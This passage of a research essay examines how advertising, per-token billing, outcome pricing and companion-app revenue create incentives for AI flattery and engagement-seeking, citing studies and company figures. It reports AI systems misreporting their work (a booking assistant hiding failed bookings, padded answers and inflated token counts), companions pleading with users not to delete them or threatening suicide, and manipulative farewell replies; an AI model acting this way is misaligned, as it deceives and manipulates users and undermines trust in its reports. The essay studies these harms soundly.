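OpenAI's promise about time spent also doesn't cover how often people visit. The company set a target for daily active users in October 2025, a few months before the ads arrived, and each visit is another chance to show one. In most campaigns, advertisers pay for clicks or purchases, so OpenAI loses little revenue by forgoing longer sessions. It would lose more by promising not to optimise for the number of people who come back each day, or for the number who ask about products.

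OpenAI describes its users to advertisers as people with "clear goals", such as planning a renovation or choosing software. Its ad revenue also rose with holiday shopping. Sarah Friar, the company's chief financial officer, said that annualized ad revenue was $2 billion before the holiday season and $3 billion after Cyber Monday on 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Advertisers were probably paying more to reach people who were about to buy, since chatbot use is unlikely to have grown by 50% in that time.

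OpenAI's annualized ad revenue reached $100 million in March 2026, according to EMARKETER's *OpenAI’s $1 billion ad run rate*, and $1 billion by the end of August, when the company was opening its ad sales to businesses in India, Europe, the Middle East and North Africa. OpenAI will still almost certainly miss its 2026 target of $2.5 billion, because four full months at the Cyber Monday rate would have brought in only $1 billion.

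OpenAI now needs advertising revenue more than it did when it made its promises. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company's total annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. Ads made up only about 6% of that total, even at the holiday peak. But when the Journal asked about the slowdown, a spokesman pointed to the advertising business, which he said was "scaling rapidly". When a company's other sales stall, it has more reason to put ads in more places or closer to the answer.

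In January, OpenAI said that people might soon be able to ask questions directly about an ad before deciding whether to buy. Someone who sees an ad for holiday cottages and asks whether the area is noisy would get a reply from an AI system in a conversation that the advertiser has paid for. It is unclear whether OpenAI's promise of independent answers would cover that reply, but a user could easily assume that it did.

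OpenAI reported in March that the ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that few people dismissed the ads. That is some evidence that users don't mind ads below an answer, but not that the answers stayed the same, since participants in Tang and colleagues' study trusted a chatbot whose answers contained ads.

No publicly known outside audit has found that advertising changed ChatGPT's answers, either to favour sponsors or to flatter users more. An auditor can open test accounts and record which of them receive ads. That would show whether OpenAI keeps ads away from teenagers and from conversations about mental health, but not whether advertising changes the answers.

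To look for sponsor steering, an auditor could ask ChatGPT the same shopping questions before and after a brand began to advertise, and count how often the answers recommended it. Free users can turn off ads in return for fewer messages, so the auditor could test for flattery by opening many new free accounts, turning off ads in a random half, and using every account to ask for advice on the same quarrels, business plans and expensive purchases.

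Such a test could still miss the most likely way for advertising to affect sycophancy, which is through OpenAI's choice of model. If both groups get the same model, they will get equally sycophantic answers, even if OpenAI chose that model because it brought in more ad revenue. Outsiders could detect this only by seeing which candidate models OpenAI compared and whether the results its managers looked at included ad revenue.

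## What does charging by use reward?

Under usage-based pricing, a company can earn money from every extra message without finding an advertiser. If it bills by the token, it also earns more from longer replies. At the Sonnet 5.5 prices given earlier, doubling a 600-token reply raises the price of a message with 2,000 tokens of conversation from 1 cent to 1.6 cents. The model also processes the longer reply again with each later message, which makes those messages slightly more expensive.

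Suppose the example user pays 3 cents a message, and each message still costs the company 1 cent to answer. The 600 messages bring in $18 a month and leave a profit of $12, or $120 over the 10 months the user stays.

| Change | Monthly profit | Expected stay | Total profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $12 | 10 months | $120 |
| 100 more messages a month | $14 | 10 months | $140 |
| Churn falls from 10% to 8% | $12 | 12.5 months | $150 |
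| 100 more messages and 8% churn | $14 | 12.5 months | $175 |
| Longer replies that raise each message's price and cost by half | $18 | 10 months | $180 |
| 100 repeat messages after errors, and 12% churn | $14 | 8.3 months | $117 |

Flattery that makes the user write more and stay longer raises profit by 46%, from $120 to $175. View-based advertising gave the same percentage gain, because it also earned a fixed profit on every message. But the extra 100 messages raise this customer's bill from $18 to $21 a month, while a user who sees ads pays nothing for them.

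Longer replies are worth even more to the company in this example, and customers have less control over them. Customers decide whether to send another message, but they don't know how long the reply will be until it arrives.

The last row covers work that needs redoing. If the model gets one message in six wrong and the customer tries again each time, the company sells 100 more messages. It loses money overall only if the errors push monthly churn above about 11.7%. Charging by use therefore rewards mistakes unless they drive away too many customers.

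### Buying from someone who knows better

A customer who reads the bill may not know how much work the job needed. Economists call such purchases credence goods. *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006) defines them as goods and services where the seller knows more than the buyer about the quality the buyer needs. After a car repair, for example, the owner can tell whether the engine runs, but not whether a small adjustment would have been enough.

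Sellers can exploit this by doing more than the customer needs (overtreatment), doing too little (undertreatment), or billing for work they didn't do (overcharging). A model company could similarly run a long chain of reasoning on an easy question, answer a hard one with a weak model, or bill for tokens the model never produced.

Knowledge seems to protect buyers. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to have one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family.

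How a seller can cheat depends on what the buyer can check. If drivers pay only when the car works, a garage can't profit from doing too little, but it can make a cheap repair and charge for an expensive one. Drivers who ask to see the replaced parts can stop it from charging for parts it never fitted, but not from replacing parts that worked. Someone who pays by the token is often in a weaker position than either driver, because they pay whether or not the answer solves their problem, and the bill may include reasoning they never see.

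Artola Velasco, Rontogiannis and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Compute Games*, show how overtreatment can survive competition. In their example, a provider charges 25% more than its costs. It can answer with 70% accuracy at a cost of 25 cents, or with 90% accuracy at a cost of $1. A user values each percentage point of accuracy at 2 cents, so the cheap mode gives the user $1.40 worth of accuracy for 31 cents, and the expensive mode gives $1.80 worth for $1.25. The user would be 54 cents better off with the cheap mode, but the provider makes 25 cents from the expensive mode and only 6 cents from the cheap one. The user stays because the provider's one competitor offers a worse deal in both modes.

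The researchers also estimated the size of the problem using open models on mathematics, science and open-ended questions. They found the market up to 19% inefficient, on a measure that compares its total benefit to users and providers with the best achievable. As a remedy, they propose an auction in which providers bid a price and an expected quality, so that extra computing is profitable only if it improves the answer enough.

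*LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries* (Erlei and Meub, 2026) tested whether repeat custom keeps sellers honest, using simulated markets where copies of GPT-5.1 played four sellers and four buyers for 16 rounds. Sellers without instructions to care about others kept cheating, and letting buyers recognise those who had cheated them had only small and inconsistent effects. The buyers looked for low prices and ignored the seller's profit on each treatment, which indicated the one it would push. A business that compares models by their price per token makes a similar mistake, because a model with a lower price per token can cost more overall if it uses three times as many tokens.

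### Padded bills and padded answers

A provider that charges by the token can overcharge customers by misreporting the number of tokens. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) points out that the same text can be split into tokens in several ways. A model might produce "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", and a dishonest provider could report four and charge the customer twice as much for the same word.

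Such a provider might be caught if it had to disclose how likely the model was to choose each token, since many false divisions would look implausible. The researchers therefore wrote a program that reports a false division only when it passes a plausibility check. With one small Llama model, the program inflated the bill by up to 11.2% under the loosest check and by 0.28% under the strictest. Competition can increase the temptation to overcharge, because a provider that inflates its token counts can advertise a lower price per token and still collect as much per answer.

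Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. "Damascus" has eight characters however the provider divides it into tokens, so a false token count earns nothing. A company that charges $10 per million tokens and averages four characters per token could charge $2.50 per million characters and keep roughly the same average profit. They acknowledge that this wouldn't stop a model from writing more characters than the customer needs.

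Auditors could also catch false token counts under the existing system. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2025) describes a test that detected misreporting after fewer than about 70 replies, with at most a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest provider. The auditor needs access to the model's token probabilities, which companies with proprietary models may not want to share.

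A provider that reports every token honestly can still make the model write too much. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested five hidden ways of lengthening answers on four open models. Every method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by only about 2 percentage points. The simplest method was an instruction that the customer can't see, and another AI model judged 97% of the resulting answers natural.

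Chen and colleagues then designed a test that customers can run themselves, which sends each question once as written and once with a request for more detail. A normal service should give a much longer answer the second time, but a service that already pads its answers has little room to add more. The test flagged seven of 15 third-party services that sell access to GPT models.

That result doesn't prove that any of the seven cheated. All seven advertised newer models, while the four services selling the older GPT-4o mini passed, so the result may partly reflect how newer models respond to requests for detail. But some services advertising the same newer models also passed. The sellers were intermediaries, so the result doesn't show how OpenAI bills its own customers.

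### When padding meets flattery

Padding an answer is different from flattering the user. A model can add needless definitions and caveats while telling the user that their plan won't work. It can also flatter them in three words, which earns almost nothing if the provider charges by the token. Within a single reply, charging by length may even favour criticism, since explaining what is wrong with a business plan usually takes longer than praising it.

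The two faults occur together when agreement leads to more paid work. Suppose a developer asks a coding agent whether to rewrite a working program in a more fashionable language. An honest answer advising against it, with reasons, might cost the developer a cent. If the agent calls the idea excellent and starts work, it might read 10 million tokens and write 1 million, which would cost $30 at Sonnet 5.5's list prices. The flattery itself would bring in little of that money, but it would encourage the developer to go ahead with the rewrite. The developer may then pay again to fix the bugs that the rewrite introduced.

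This incentive has limits. Good advice doesn't necessarily lose the company a sale, because the developer may spend the $30 on a more useful project. Customers also notice wasted money more easily than a pleasant but misleading conversation. The incentive is stronger when the harm from a bad plan appears months later, or when customers blame their own idea instead of the agent that endorsed it.

There is little public evidence on flattery in paid coding and business tools. Conlon and Schwardmann's 54-model comparison doesn't show how often a coding agent approves a bad design, and Anderson and colleagues' argument about usage-based pricing is untested. Researchers could test this directly by giving coding agents flawed plans, recording how often they object before starting work, and comparing products that charge by the token with those that charge a flat fee.

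### When the person chatting doesn't pay

Businesses that buy tokens can often judge a model's work better than a person asking for advice can. A software firm can run tests on the code, and a shop can count how many customers contact it again about the same problem. If a flattering model produces more errors, these buyers can compare models by the full cost of finished work, including repairs. How much they can discipline sellers depends on whether they measure this cost and whether they can easily switch.

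But the employee who uses the model may want something different from the employer who pays for it. A programmer may prefer an assistant that admires their code, and has little reason to worry about how many tokens it uses.

Computer repair, an older credence good, shows what can happen when sellers know that someone else is paying. Economists sent undercover customers to 61 Austrian repair shops with computers that had the same faulty memory module, and half of the customers said that insurance would cover the bill. Boing Boing's *Electronics repair shops overbill for labor when the customer has insurance* (2016) describes the method. The average bill was about €70 without insurance and more than 80% higher with it. Shops fitted unnecessary parts and charged for too many hours of work.

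Employer reimbursement had a smaller effect on taxi fares in Athens, in an experiment described in LSE Business Review by Balafoutas, one of the economists who ran it. Four researchers pretended not to know the city and took 400 rides, mentioning on half of them that their employer would reimburse the fare. Those rides cost 6.7% more on average. Drivers didn't take longer routes, but they charged dishonestly on 37% of the reimbursed rides, for example by inventing surcharges, compared with 20% of the others.

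These studies concern dishonest sellers, not flattering ones, but they suggest that people do less to restrain a seller when someone else is paying. A company that relies on employees' ratings to choose an AI model could also end up paying for flattery that only the employees enjoy.

The split works differently in a companion app that buys tokens from a model company. Suppose the app's maker pays 3 cents a message and charges users a flat $20 a month. A user who sends 600 messages leaves the maker with $2, and another 100 messages would turn that into a $1 loss. The model company profits from longer chats, but the app's maker has a strong reason to prevent them.

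If the app instead sells messages at 5 cents each, the maker and the model company each earn 2 cents from every extra message, so both profit from anything that keeps the user talking. The maker also writes the system prompt, so it can tell the model to be adoring, and it will judge the result by what users spend. This gives it a reason to add flattery that sells messages, even though a software firm that buys the same model has a reason to remove flattery that causes errors. The app's pricing therefore matters more to the person chatting than the model company's pricing does.

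### Paying for a finished task

Some customer-service companies charge for results instead of tokens. Intercom, a software company, charges businesses $0.99 per outcome for its AI agent, Fin, beyond the 50 outcomes included in a $49 monthly plan. Most outcomes are resolutions, in which a customer either confirms that Fin solved the problem or leaves without asking for more help. Intercom charges only once per conversation, however many questions Fin answers.

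Charging per resolved problem removes the reward for padding. If each message costs a cent to produce, a 99-cent fee leaves 94 cents after five messages and 79 after twenty. It also resembles paying a garage only if the car works. In Erlei and Meub's markets, a rule that forced sellers to solve the buyer's problem brought every buyer into the market, whereas one-off markets without the rule mostly broke down. But Dulleck and Kerschbamer's analysis requires that someone can verify the result, and a support conversation often provides only weak evidence that the problem was solved.

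Under Fin's terms, a conversation counts as an "assumed resolution" if the customer doesn't reply within 24 hours of an answer. A frustrated customer who leaves therefore costs the business 99 cents, the same as a satisfied one. If the customer asks for a human, or Fin detects the frustration and hands over the conversation, the business pays nothing, unless it had set up that handover as part of a procedure.

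The contract thus gives Fin's maker a reason to solve problems, but also a reason to send people away content. Suppose a customer whose warranty has expired asks whether they will get a refund for a damaged lamp. The reply "Of course, you're completely right to be upset, and it's on its way" may earn a thank-you, which confirms the resolution. Telling them that the warranty has expired may lead to an argument and a request for a human. Fin's maker deducts the charge if the customer returns to the same conversation when no refund arrives, but if they telephone instead, the conversation may still count as resolved. The booking assistant in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to hide failed bookings for much the same reason.

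Zendesk, a competitor, criticises companies that charge for a conversation that "simply ends". According to Zendesk's *About automated resolutions for AI agents*, a language model checks conversations before they count as resolved. For standard messaging agents, the system waits for 72 hours of inactivity and checks that the reply was relevant. For advanced agents, the model reads the conversation to judge whether the agent satisfied the request. TechRadar reports that Zendesk has since committed to charging only for resolutions a dedicated evaluation model has verified.

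A second model that judges whether a problem was resolved may be less easily swayed by a friendly tone than a tired customer, but if it reads only the conversation, it can't verify that the refund reached the customer's bank. The seller also supplies this model and earns more when its judgments are lenient. A business could reduce both problems by checking a random sample of resolutions against its refund records and later complaints.

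Intercom's prices for sales work show why it matters who judges the result. Intercom charges $9.99 when Fin decides that a prospect meets the business's criteria and $0.99 when it decides that they don't. If Fin were too optimistic about doubtful prospects, Intercom would earn about ten times as much for each one, and the sales team would get the good news it hoped for. The business could discover this by counting how many of those prospects eventually buy, but by then it would have paid for the leads and for the time its staff spent pursuing them.

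## What have companion apps done to keep people talking and paying?

Companion apps sell conversation with a virtual friend or partner. Unlike a coding assistant's task, that conversation is never finished, and the company needs people to keep wanting to talk. If the pursuit of revenue leads companies to flatter users or make them dependent, the effect should be easiest to see in these apps.

### Replies to a goodbye

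Many people say goodbye to an AI companion before they close the app. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) found farewells in about 12% to 23% of conversations in three sets of chat records, and in more than half of the longest conversations. A farewell signals that the user is about to leave, and the app can still send one more reply before they do.

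To see how companies use their apps' replies to a goodbye, the researchers held 200 short conversations with each of six popular apps. GPT-4o played the user, sending four ordinary messages and then a farewell. Two people checked each of the 1,200 replies for emotional manipulation. They found it in 37.4% of the replies from five of the apps and in none from Flourish, a wellness app. If real users say goodbye in 12% to 23% of conversations, such replies would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations.

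The researchers tested the tactics in experiments with more than 3,300 US adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a GPT-4 companion called Jessie, then said goodbye. Jessie replied with either a friendly goodbye or one of five manipulative messages based on the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

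| Reply to the farewell | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Messages sent afterwards | Extra time in the chat | Intention to leave the app (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 seconds | 46 |
| Hints at something the user will miss | 16% | 3.60 | 98 seconds | 43 |
| Describes physically holding the user back | 13% | 1.59 | 63 seconds | 74 |
| Presses the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 seconds | 60 |
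| Suggests the user is leaving too soon | 34% | 0.98 | 43 seconds | 48 |
| Says the companion needs the user | 21% | 0.93 | 42 seconds | 70 |
| Ignores the farewell | 3% | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

All five tactics kept people in the chat longer. The most effective was a hint that Jessie had one more thing to say, which increased the number of messages about 14-fold. The hint added between three and four messages and less than 90 seconds to the chat. The multiple is large because hardly anyone keeps writing after an ordinary goodbye.

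Curiosity explained much of the response to the hint, and anger explained some of the extra messages after every tactic. Enjoyment didn't explain why people stayed. The researchers read 250 of the continued conversations and found that three-quarters of participants had repeated that they wanted to leave. Many were being polite, and some offered to come back later. In a further experiment with 1,160 people, the hint worked as well after five minutes of chat as after 15, so it didn't require a long relationship.

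The needy and forceful replies made people more inclined to leave the app for good, but the hint did not. Participants were imagining an app they had never used, so their ratings may not predict actual cancellations. The neutral reply was also curt ("Okay. That's all for now"), which may have put some people off and made the other replies look less harmful.

If the effect lasted, someone who said goodbye once a day and always received the hint would send about 100 extra messages a month. The earlier examples used the same increase, which raised profit under view-based ads and lowered it under a flat fee. The hint would probably become less effective once users learned that the "one more thing" was rarely worth hearing. The experiments tested the hint only once on each person.

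The apps' replies suggest that the companies hadn't carefully tested which tactic works best. The hint was the most effective and had no measurable drawback, yet it made up only 16% of the manipulative replies. About half involved neediness, pressure or restraint, all of which made people more inclined to leave. Some of this behaviour may come from models imitating clingy lovers in fiction. De Freitas and colleagues couldn't tell whether it came from training, developers' instructions or something else.

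### Did the apps with ads manipulate more?

The six apps earned money in different ways at the time of the audit.

| App | Showed ads | Sold paid features | Manipulative replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | Yes | Yes | 59% |
| Talkie | Yes | Yes | 57% |
| Replika | No | Yes | 31% |
| Character.AI | No | Yes | 26.5% |
| Chai | Yes | Yes | 13.5% |
| Flourish | No | No | 0% |

On average, the three apps with ads gave manipulative replies to 43% of farewells, compared with 29% for the two that only sold paid features. This fits the theory that advertising rewards longer conversations, but Chai showed ads and had a lower rate than Replika or Character.AI, which did not. The rates for Chai and PolyBuzz, which both showed ads, differed by 45.5 percentage points, about three times the difference between the two group averages.

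The apps also differ in many ways besides revenue. Replika and Flourish each offer a single supportive companion, while the others offer many characters. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, the researchers chose popular characters at random, and a character written as a jealous boyfriend will act jealous however the app makes money. The apps may also run on different models and attract different users. Unlike the others, Flourish has no ads or paid features, focuses on mental health, and is a public benefit corporation, a company committed to a public purpose as well as to profit. Any of these differences could explain its perfect record. Six apps are too few for any statistical method to separate so many possible causes.

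Character.AI introduced ads in mid-2025, shortly after the audit. Repeating the same 200 conversations a few months later would have shown whether its farewells had become more manipulative, though the researchers would have had to allow for other changes, such as the restrictions Character.AI began placing on under-18s that October.

### Coins, levels and locked memories

Companies can also keep people paying through the design of the app around the chat. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined five widely used companion apps: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, a researcher followed a script through each app, from signing up to buying and cancelling a subscription. Other team members studied recordings of these sessions for "dark patterns", designs that benefit a company at the user's expense. They counted 276, and also searched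 13,984 app store reviews for complaints about such designs.

All five apps sell an in-app currency, which makes it harder to see what anything costs and can leave people with change they can't spend. For example, if coins come in packs of 500 and a gift for the companion costs 300, the buyer has 200 left over and a reason to return or buy another pack. Linky lets users gamble its currency on randomly drawn cards.

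The apps often revealed a charge only after the user had become interested. Paradot displayed a notice that the companion was forming memories of the user, then prompted the user to upgrade before showing the memories. HiWaifu listed features as free and put their limits in the small print. Replika, Nomi and Paradot left out important details of what a subscription included, and every app except Nomi made it unclear how to cancel.

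Other features reward frequent visits. Replika, Linky and Paradot give users currency for opening the app each day, and Linky puts this reward on the page that sells subscriptions. The same three apps assign levels to the user's relationship with a character, and higher levels can unlock more "intimacy". HiWaifu plays a full-screen video ad every time someone opens a chat and suggests similar characters when they close the chat. It therefore earns more from several short chats than from one long one, so a company's ad format can affect which habits it encourages.

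Some apps use the user's relationship with the companion to sell. Replika shows the companion's animated figure behind its subscription offers, and the figure expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. When a researcher told each app's companion that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app, Nomi's companion pleaded with the researcher to stay, while Linky's and Replika's asked why.

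Rauh and colleagues didn't measure whether these designs made people spend more. They observed only a new user's experience, and sometimes disagreed about whether a design was ordinary marketing or a dark pattern. But the designs would work equally well with an honest companion, since a user could spend $50 on coins and daily rewards without receiving an undeserved compliment.

### Flattery, guilt and quarrels

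Most of the farewell tactics are the opposite of sycophancy, because a sycophantic companion would agree when the user wanted to leave. Meta found similar behavior when it trained a model on users' heart reactions and the model began saying goodbye too early. A test for sycophancy therefore wouldn't detect a companion that used guilt or curiosity to keep people from leaving.

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Chen and Hiniker, 2026) documents both kinds of behaviour in romantic relationships with AI. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had begun such a relationship between the ages of 18 and 25, and 13 of them also shared chat excerpts. Some used companion apps such as Character.AI, Replika and Kindroid, while others used general assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini.

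Several participants described flattery. One woman told her companion, on the app BIMOBIMO, that she gave up easily when things got hard. It replied that retreating was a smart way of protecting herself. She came to trust the companion more and asked for its judgement more often. Another participant said she turned to hers because it reliably took her side against her boyfriend. Flattery seems to have increased use in both cases, and in the first, the companion's judgement may have begun to replace the user's own.

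The woman on BIMOBIMO also argued with her companion, which would angrily block her until she won it back. These arguments quickly used up her free daily messages, and then she had to pay for more, so the company made money when the companion was disagreeable.

Others described guilt. When a ChatGPT user mentioned that he was tired of studying, his companion replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He immediately asked what was worrying it. When a Character.AI user tried to leave a possessive companion, it threatened suicide. The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship. The forceful replies in the farewell experiments similarly made people more inclined to leave.

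Chen and Hiniker can't show how common such experiences are, because they recruited partly from people who had written publicly about their AI relationships and let participants choose which chats to share. The interviews show that one companion can flatter, quarrel and plead with the same person, so a company's retention figures may not reveal which of these kept that person using the app.

### Relief from loneliness

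People may also stay because a companion helps them. Earlier research by De Freitas and other colleagues found that companions reduce loneliness, largely by making people feel heard. According to a summary quoted in Contrary Research's *Character.AI*, companions reduced loneliness about as well as talking to another person did, and better than activities such as watching YouTube. In one of the studies, people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week.

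Some of the people Chen and Hiniker interviewed described the same benefit. A man who felt that his family didn't understand his autism paid $40 for his companion and thought it was worth the money because it helped his mental health. The companion had told him an invented story about its own family disliking its autism too, which may have given him real relief.

These benefits make retention hard to judge. A lonely person who renews every month may have found something valuable, and the company deserves to be paid for it. But people can feel heard without getting good advice, and Ibrahim and colleagues found that people felt more understood by a sycophantic chatbot than by a neutral one. Flattery could account for part of the relief. The longer-term effects are also mixed. Chen and Hiniker cite a randomised trial in which, for some groups of people, a relationship with a companion took time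 and energy away from those with other people.

Attachment also gives a company power over its users. When Replika withdrew erotic role-play in 2023, users reported reactions that resembled grief. Rauh and colleagues cite this distress as evidence that such features give companies leverage. Companies can use that leverage to charge users to keep parts of the relationship.

### Did Character.AI's long conversations pay?

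In 2025, Character.AI's users spent an average of 80 minutes a day with its characters, compared with 84 minutes for YouTube and 70 for Instagram, according to The Decoder's *Character.ai keeps young people glued to their smartphones*. By October 2026, the company put the figure at about 120 minutes in a sworn declaration to a bankruptcy court.

*Character.ai loses $8m a month despite $2.5m in monthly ad sales* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a declaration that describes the company's finances. In August 2026, Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users and $5.3 million in revenue, with $2.8 million from subscriptions and $2.5 million from ads. It was losing $8 million to $9 million a month.

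That revenue comes to about 44 cents per monthly user. If all of them had chatted for two hours every day, the company would have earned less than a cent per hour of chat. The true hourly figure is probably higher, because many monthly users don't open the app every day, but it is still very low.

Character.AI spent more on computing than it earned. It spent $56.1 million on computing from January to August 2026, or about $7 million a month, according to PYMNTS's *Character.ai Bankruptcy Exposes the High Cost of AI Companionship* (2026). Monthly computing costs were $13.8 million in 2024 and $10 million in 2025, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026), which relays figures from the news site 404 Media. The company had saved money by adapting open-weight models instead of developing its own.

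Character.AI used to rely mainly on a $9.99 monthly subscription for extras such as voice calls, according to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*. At that price, $2.8 million a month would mean about 280,000 subscribers, or a little over 2% of users. To earn more from its users, the company added ads in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. Ad revenue grew fivefold in 13 months, but only to about 21 cents a month per user. ChatGPT's ads brought in about 25 cents per weekly user at their holiday peak, so Character.AI's very long conversations don't seem to have made its users especially valuable to advertisers.

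They also exposed the company to legal claims. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Character.AI settled several lawsuits earlier in 2026 that accused it of driving teenagers to self-harm and suicide. The Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued the company and its founders in January, alleging that they had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. By then, Character.AI had begun to bar under-18s from open-ended chats, which removed some of its audience.

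Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. Its chief executive blamed "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). Koebler (2026), in *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, reports that the company's filings describe a business that was unsustainable even without the lawsuits. Computing and staff together cost about $9.5 million a month in 2026, and the company would have lost more than $4 million a month with no legal bills.

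In December, a company newly formed by an investment firm won the auction for Character.AI's app with a bid of over $32 million in cash and other consideration, according to Character.AI's statement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The cash part was $24.7 million, and the deal still needed court approval, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney separately agreed to pay $20 million, mainly for a licence to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Investors had valued Character.AI at $1 billion in 2023.

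Character.AI's failure shows that two hours of daily use can be unprofitable, but companies still have reasons to seek it. The company was valued at $1 billion long before it had substantial revenue, so a large and devoted audience can attract investment even while the company loses money. If computing had cost a tenth as much, the same users would also have brought in more than Character.AI spent on computing and staff. While Character.AI was failing, companion apps as a group earned $150 million in mobile revenue in the first quarter of 2026, more than 12 times as much as three years earlier, according to PYMNTS.

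## What does social media show about advertising and compulsive use?

In February 2026, the researcher Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI over the ads in ChatGPT. In an essay that DT Next reprinted as *OpenAI Is Making the Mistakes Facebook Made. I Quit*, she argued that Facebook had gradually broken its promises to users because advertising rewarded engagement above all else, and that OpenAI might do the same. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026) reports that she doesn't object to ads in themselves, since models are expensive to run.

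Rajendra-Nicolucci and Zuckerman, who study digital public infrastructure, give the usual explanation of how ads encourage compulsive use. A platform that holds people's attention for longer can show them more ads and collect more data for targeting. It also answers to advertisers and shareholders, whose interests may differ from those of its users.

Hitzig assumes in her warning that advertising made social media compulsive, and that chatbots are similar enough for it to happen again. There is good evidence that people use social media more than they want to, but much less evidence that advertising is the reason. Hitzig also suspects that OpenAI was already making ChatGPT more flattering to get more daily users. The flattering GPT-4o update of April 2025 brought people back more often, but ChatGPT had no ads at the time.

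### More time than people want to spend

In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) measured how much of their phone use people would rather avoid. They recruited about 2,000 American adults in 2020 and recorded how long each spent on Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, YouTube and web browsers.

To test for habit, the researchers offered a random group $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day, or 39%. Using the apps less weakened the habit, so the group still used them 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments stopped, and 12 minutes a day less in the three weeks after that.

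To test for self-control problems, the economists let another random group set daily time limits, most of which they couldn't immediately override. Nobody paid them to set limits, but 78% set ones that restricted their use and kept them until the final weeks. Their use fell by 22 minutes a day over 12 weeks. On average, participants would have given up $4.20 to keep the tool for three weeks, even though they could have cut back without it.

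The 22-minute figure understates the problem because overusing an app also strengthens the habit of using it. When Allcott and colleagues included this effect in an economic model, they estimated that people without self-control problems would use the apps 48 minutes a day, or 31%, less. Self-control problems added less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants but more than 100 minutes for 13%.

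The 31% figure depends on the model's assumptions, and the participants were volunteers studied just after the pandemic began. People can overuse a product and still benefit from it. In a later policy brief, *Digital addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2026) estimate that self-control problems cost American social media users about $20 billion a year. They estimate the total benefit of a single platform at between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year.

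The experiment measured something close to dependence as defined earlier, so it is a good template for a study of chatbots. Researchers could offer subscribers a daily message limit and count how many accept it. But every participant in the experiment used the same mostly ad-funded apps, so the results can't show how much of the extra use advertising caused.

### What people look at and what they say they want

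A ranking system that learns from behaviour can show people posts they would rather not see. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested this with 806 Twitter users in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. For each user, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown, using a browser extension, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Participants rated all the tweets in random order, without knowing which list each came from.

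Twitter's engagement-based ranking showed people angrier tweets than the chronological list did (by 0.47 standard deviations), and its political tweets were more hostile to the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Participants wanted to see its political tweets less than those in the chronological list (by 0.18), though they slightly preferred its tweets overall. Twitter's own experiments had found that this ranking made people spend more time on the site, so for political tweets, time spent was a poor measure of what people wanted to see.

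One possible remedy is to show people what they say they want to see. Milli and colleagues simulated this by building a third list from the ten tweets each person most wanted to see, out of the roughly 20 they had rated. This list contained less anger and hostility, but nearly all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, and the list contained fewer tweets from political opponents.

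This result may be more relevant to sycophancy than the original ranking is. Ranking by engagement favoured tweets that provoked people, while ranking by what people said they wanted favoured tweets that matched their views. A chatbot company that switched from tracking time spent to relying on thumbs-up ratings could therefore make its product less compulsive but more flattering. However, the researchers had only about 20 tweets per person to choose from, and a larger pool might have included polite disagreement that people were glad to read.

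### Does removing hostile posts cost a platform money?

If unpleasant posts keep people on a site, an ad-funded company loses money by hiding them. ProMarket's *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media* (2025), by one of the researchers who tested this, explains that negative events have an unusually strong effect on human behaviour, so rude or hostile posts may hold the attention of people who dislike them.

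Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025), in *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, recruited 742 people who used Facebook, Twitter or YouTube on a computer. For six weeks, a browser extension secretly hid toxic content from a randomly chosen group of participants. It hid any post, comment or reply that software predicted at least 30% of readers would call toxic, which amounted to 7% of what the group would have seen.

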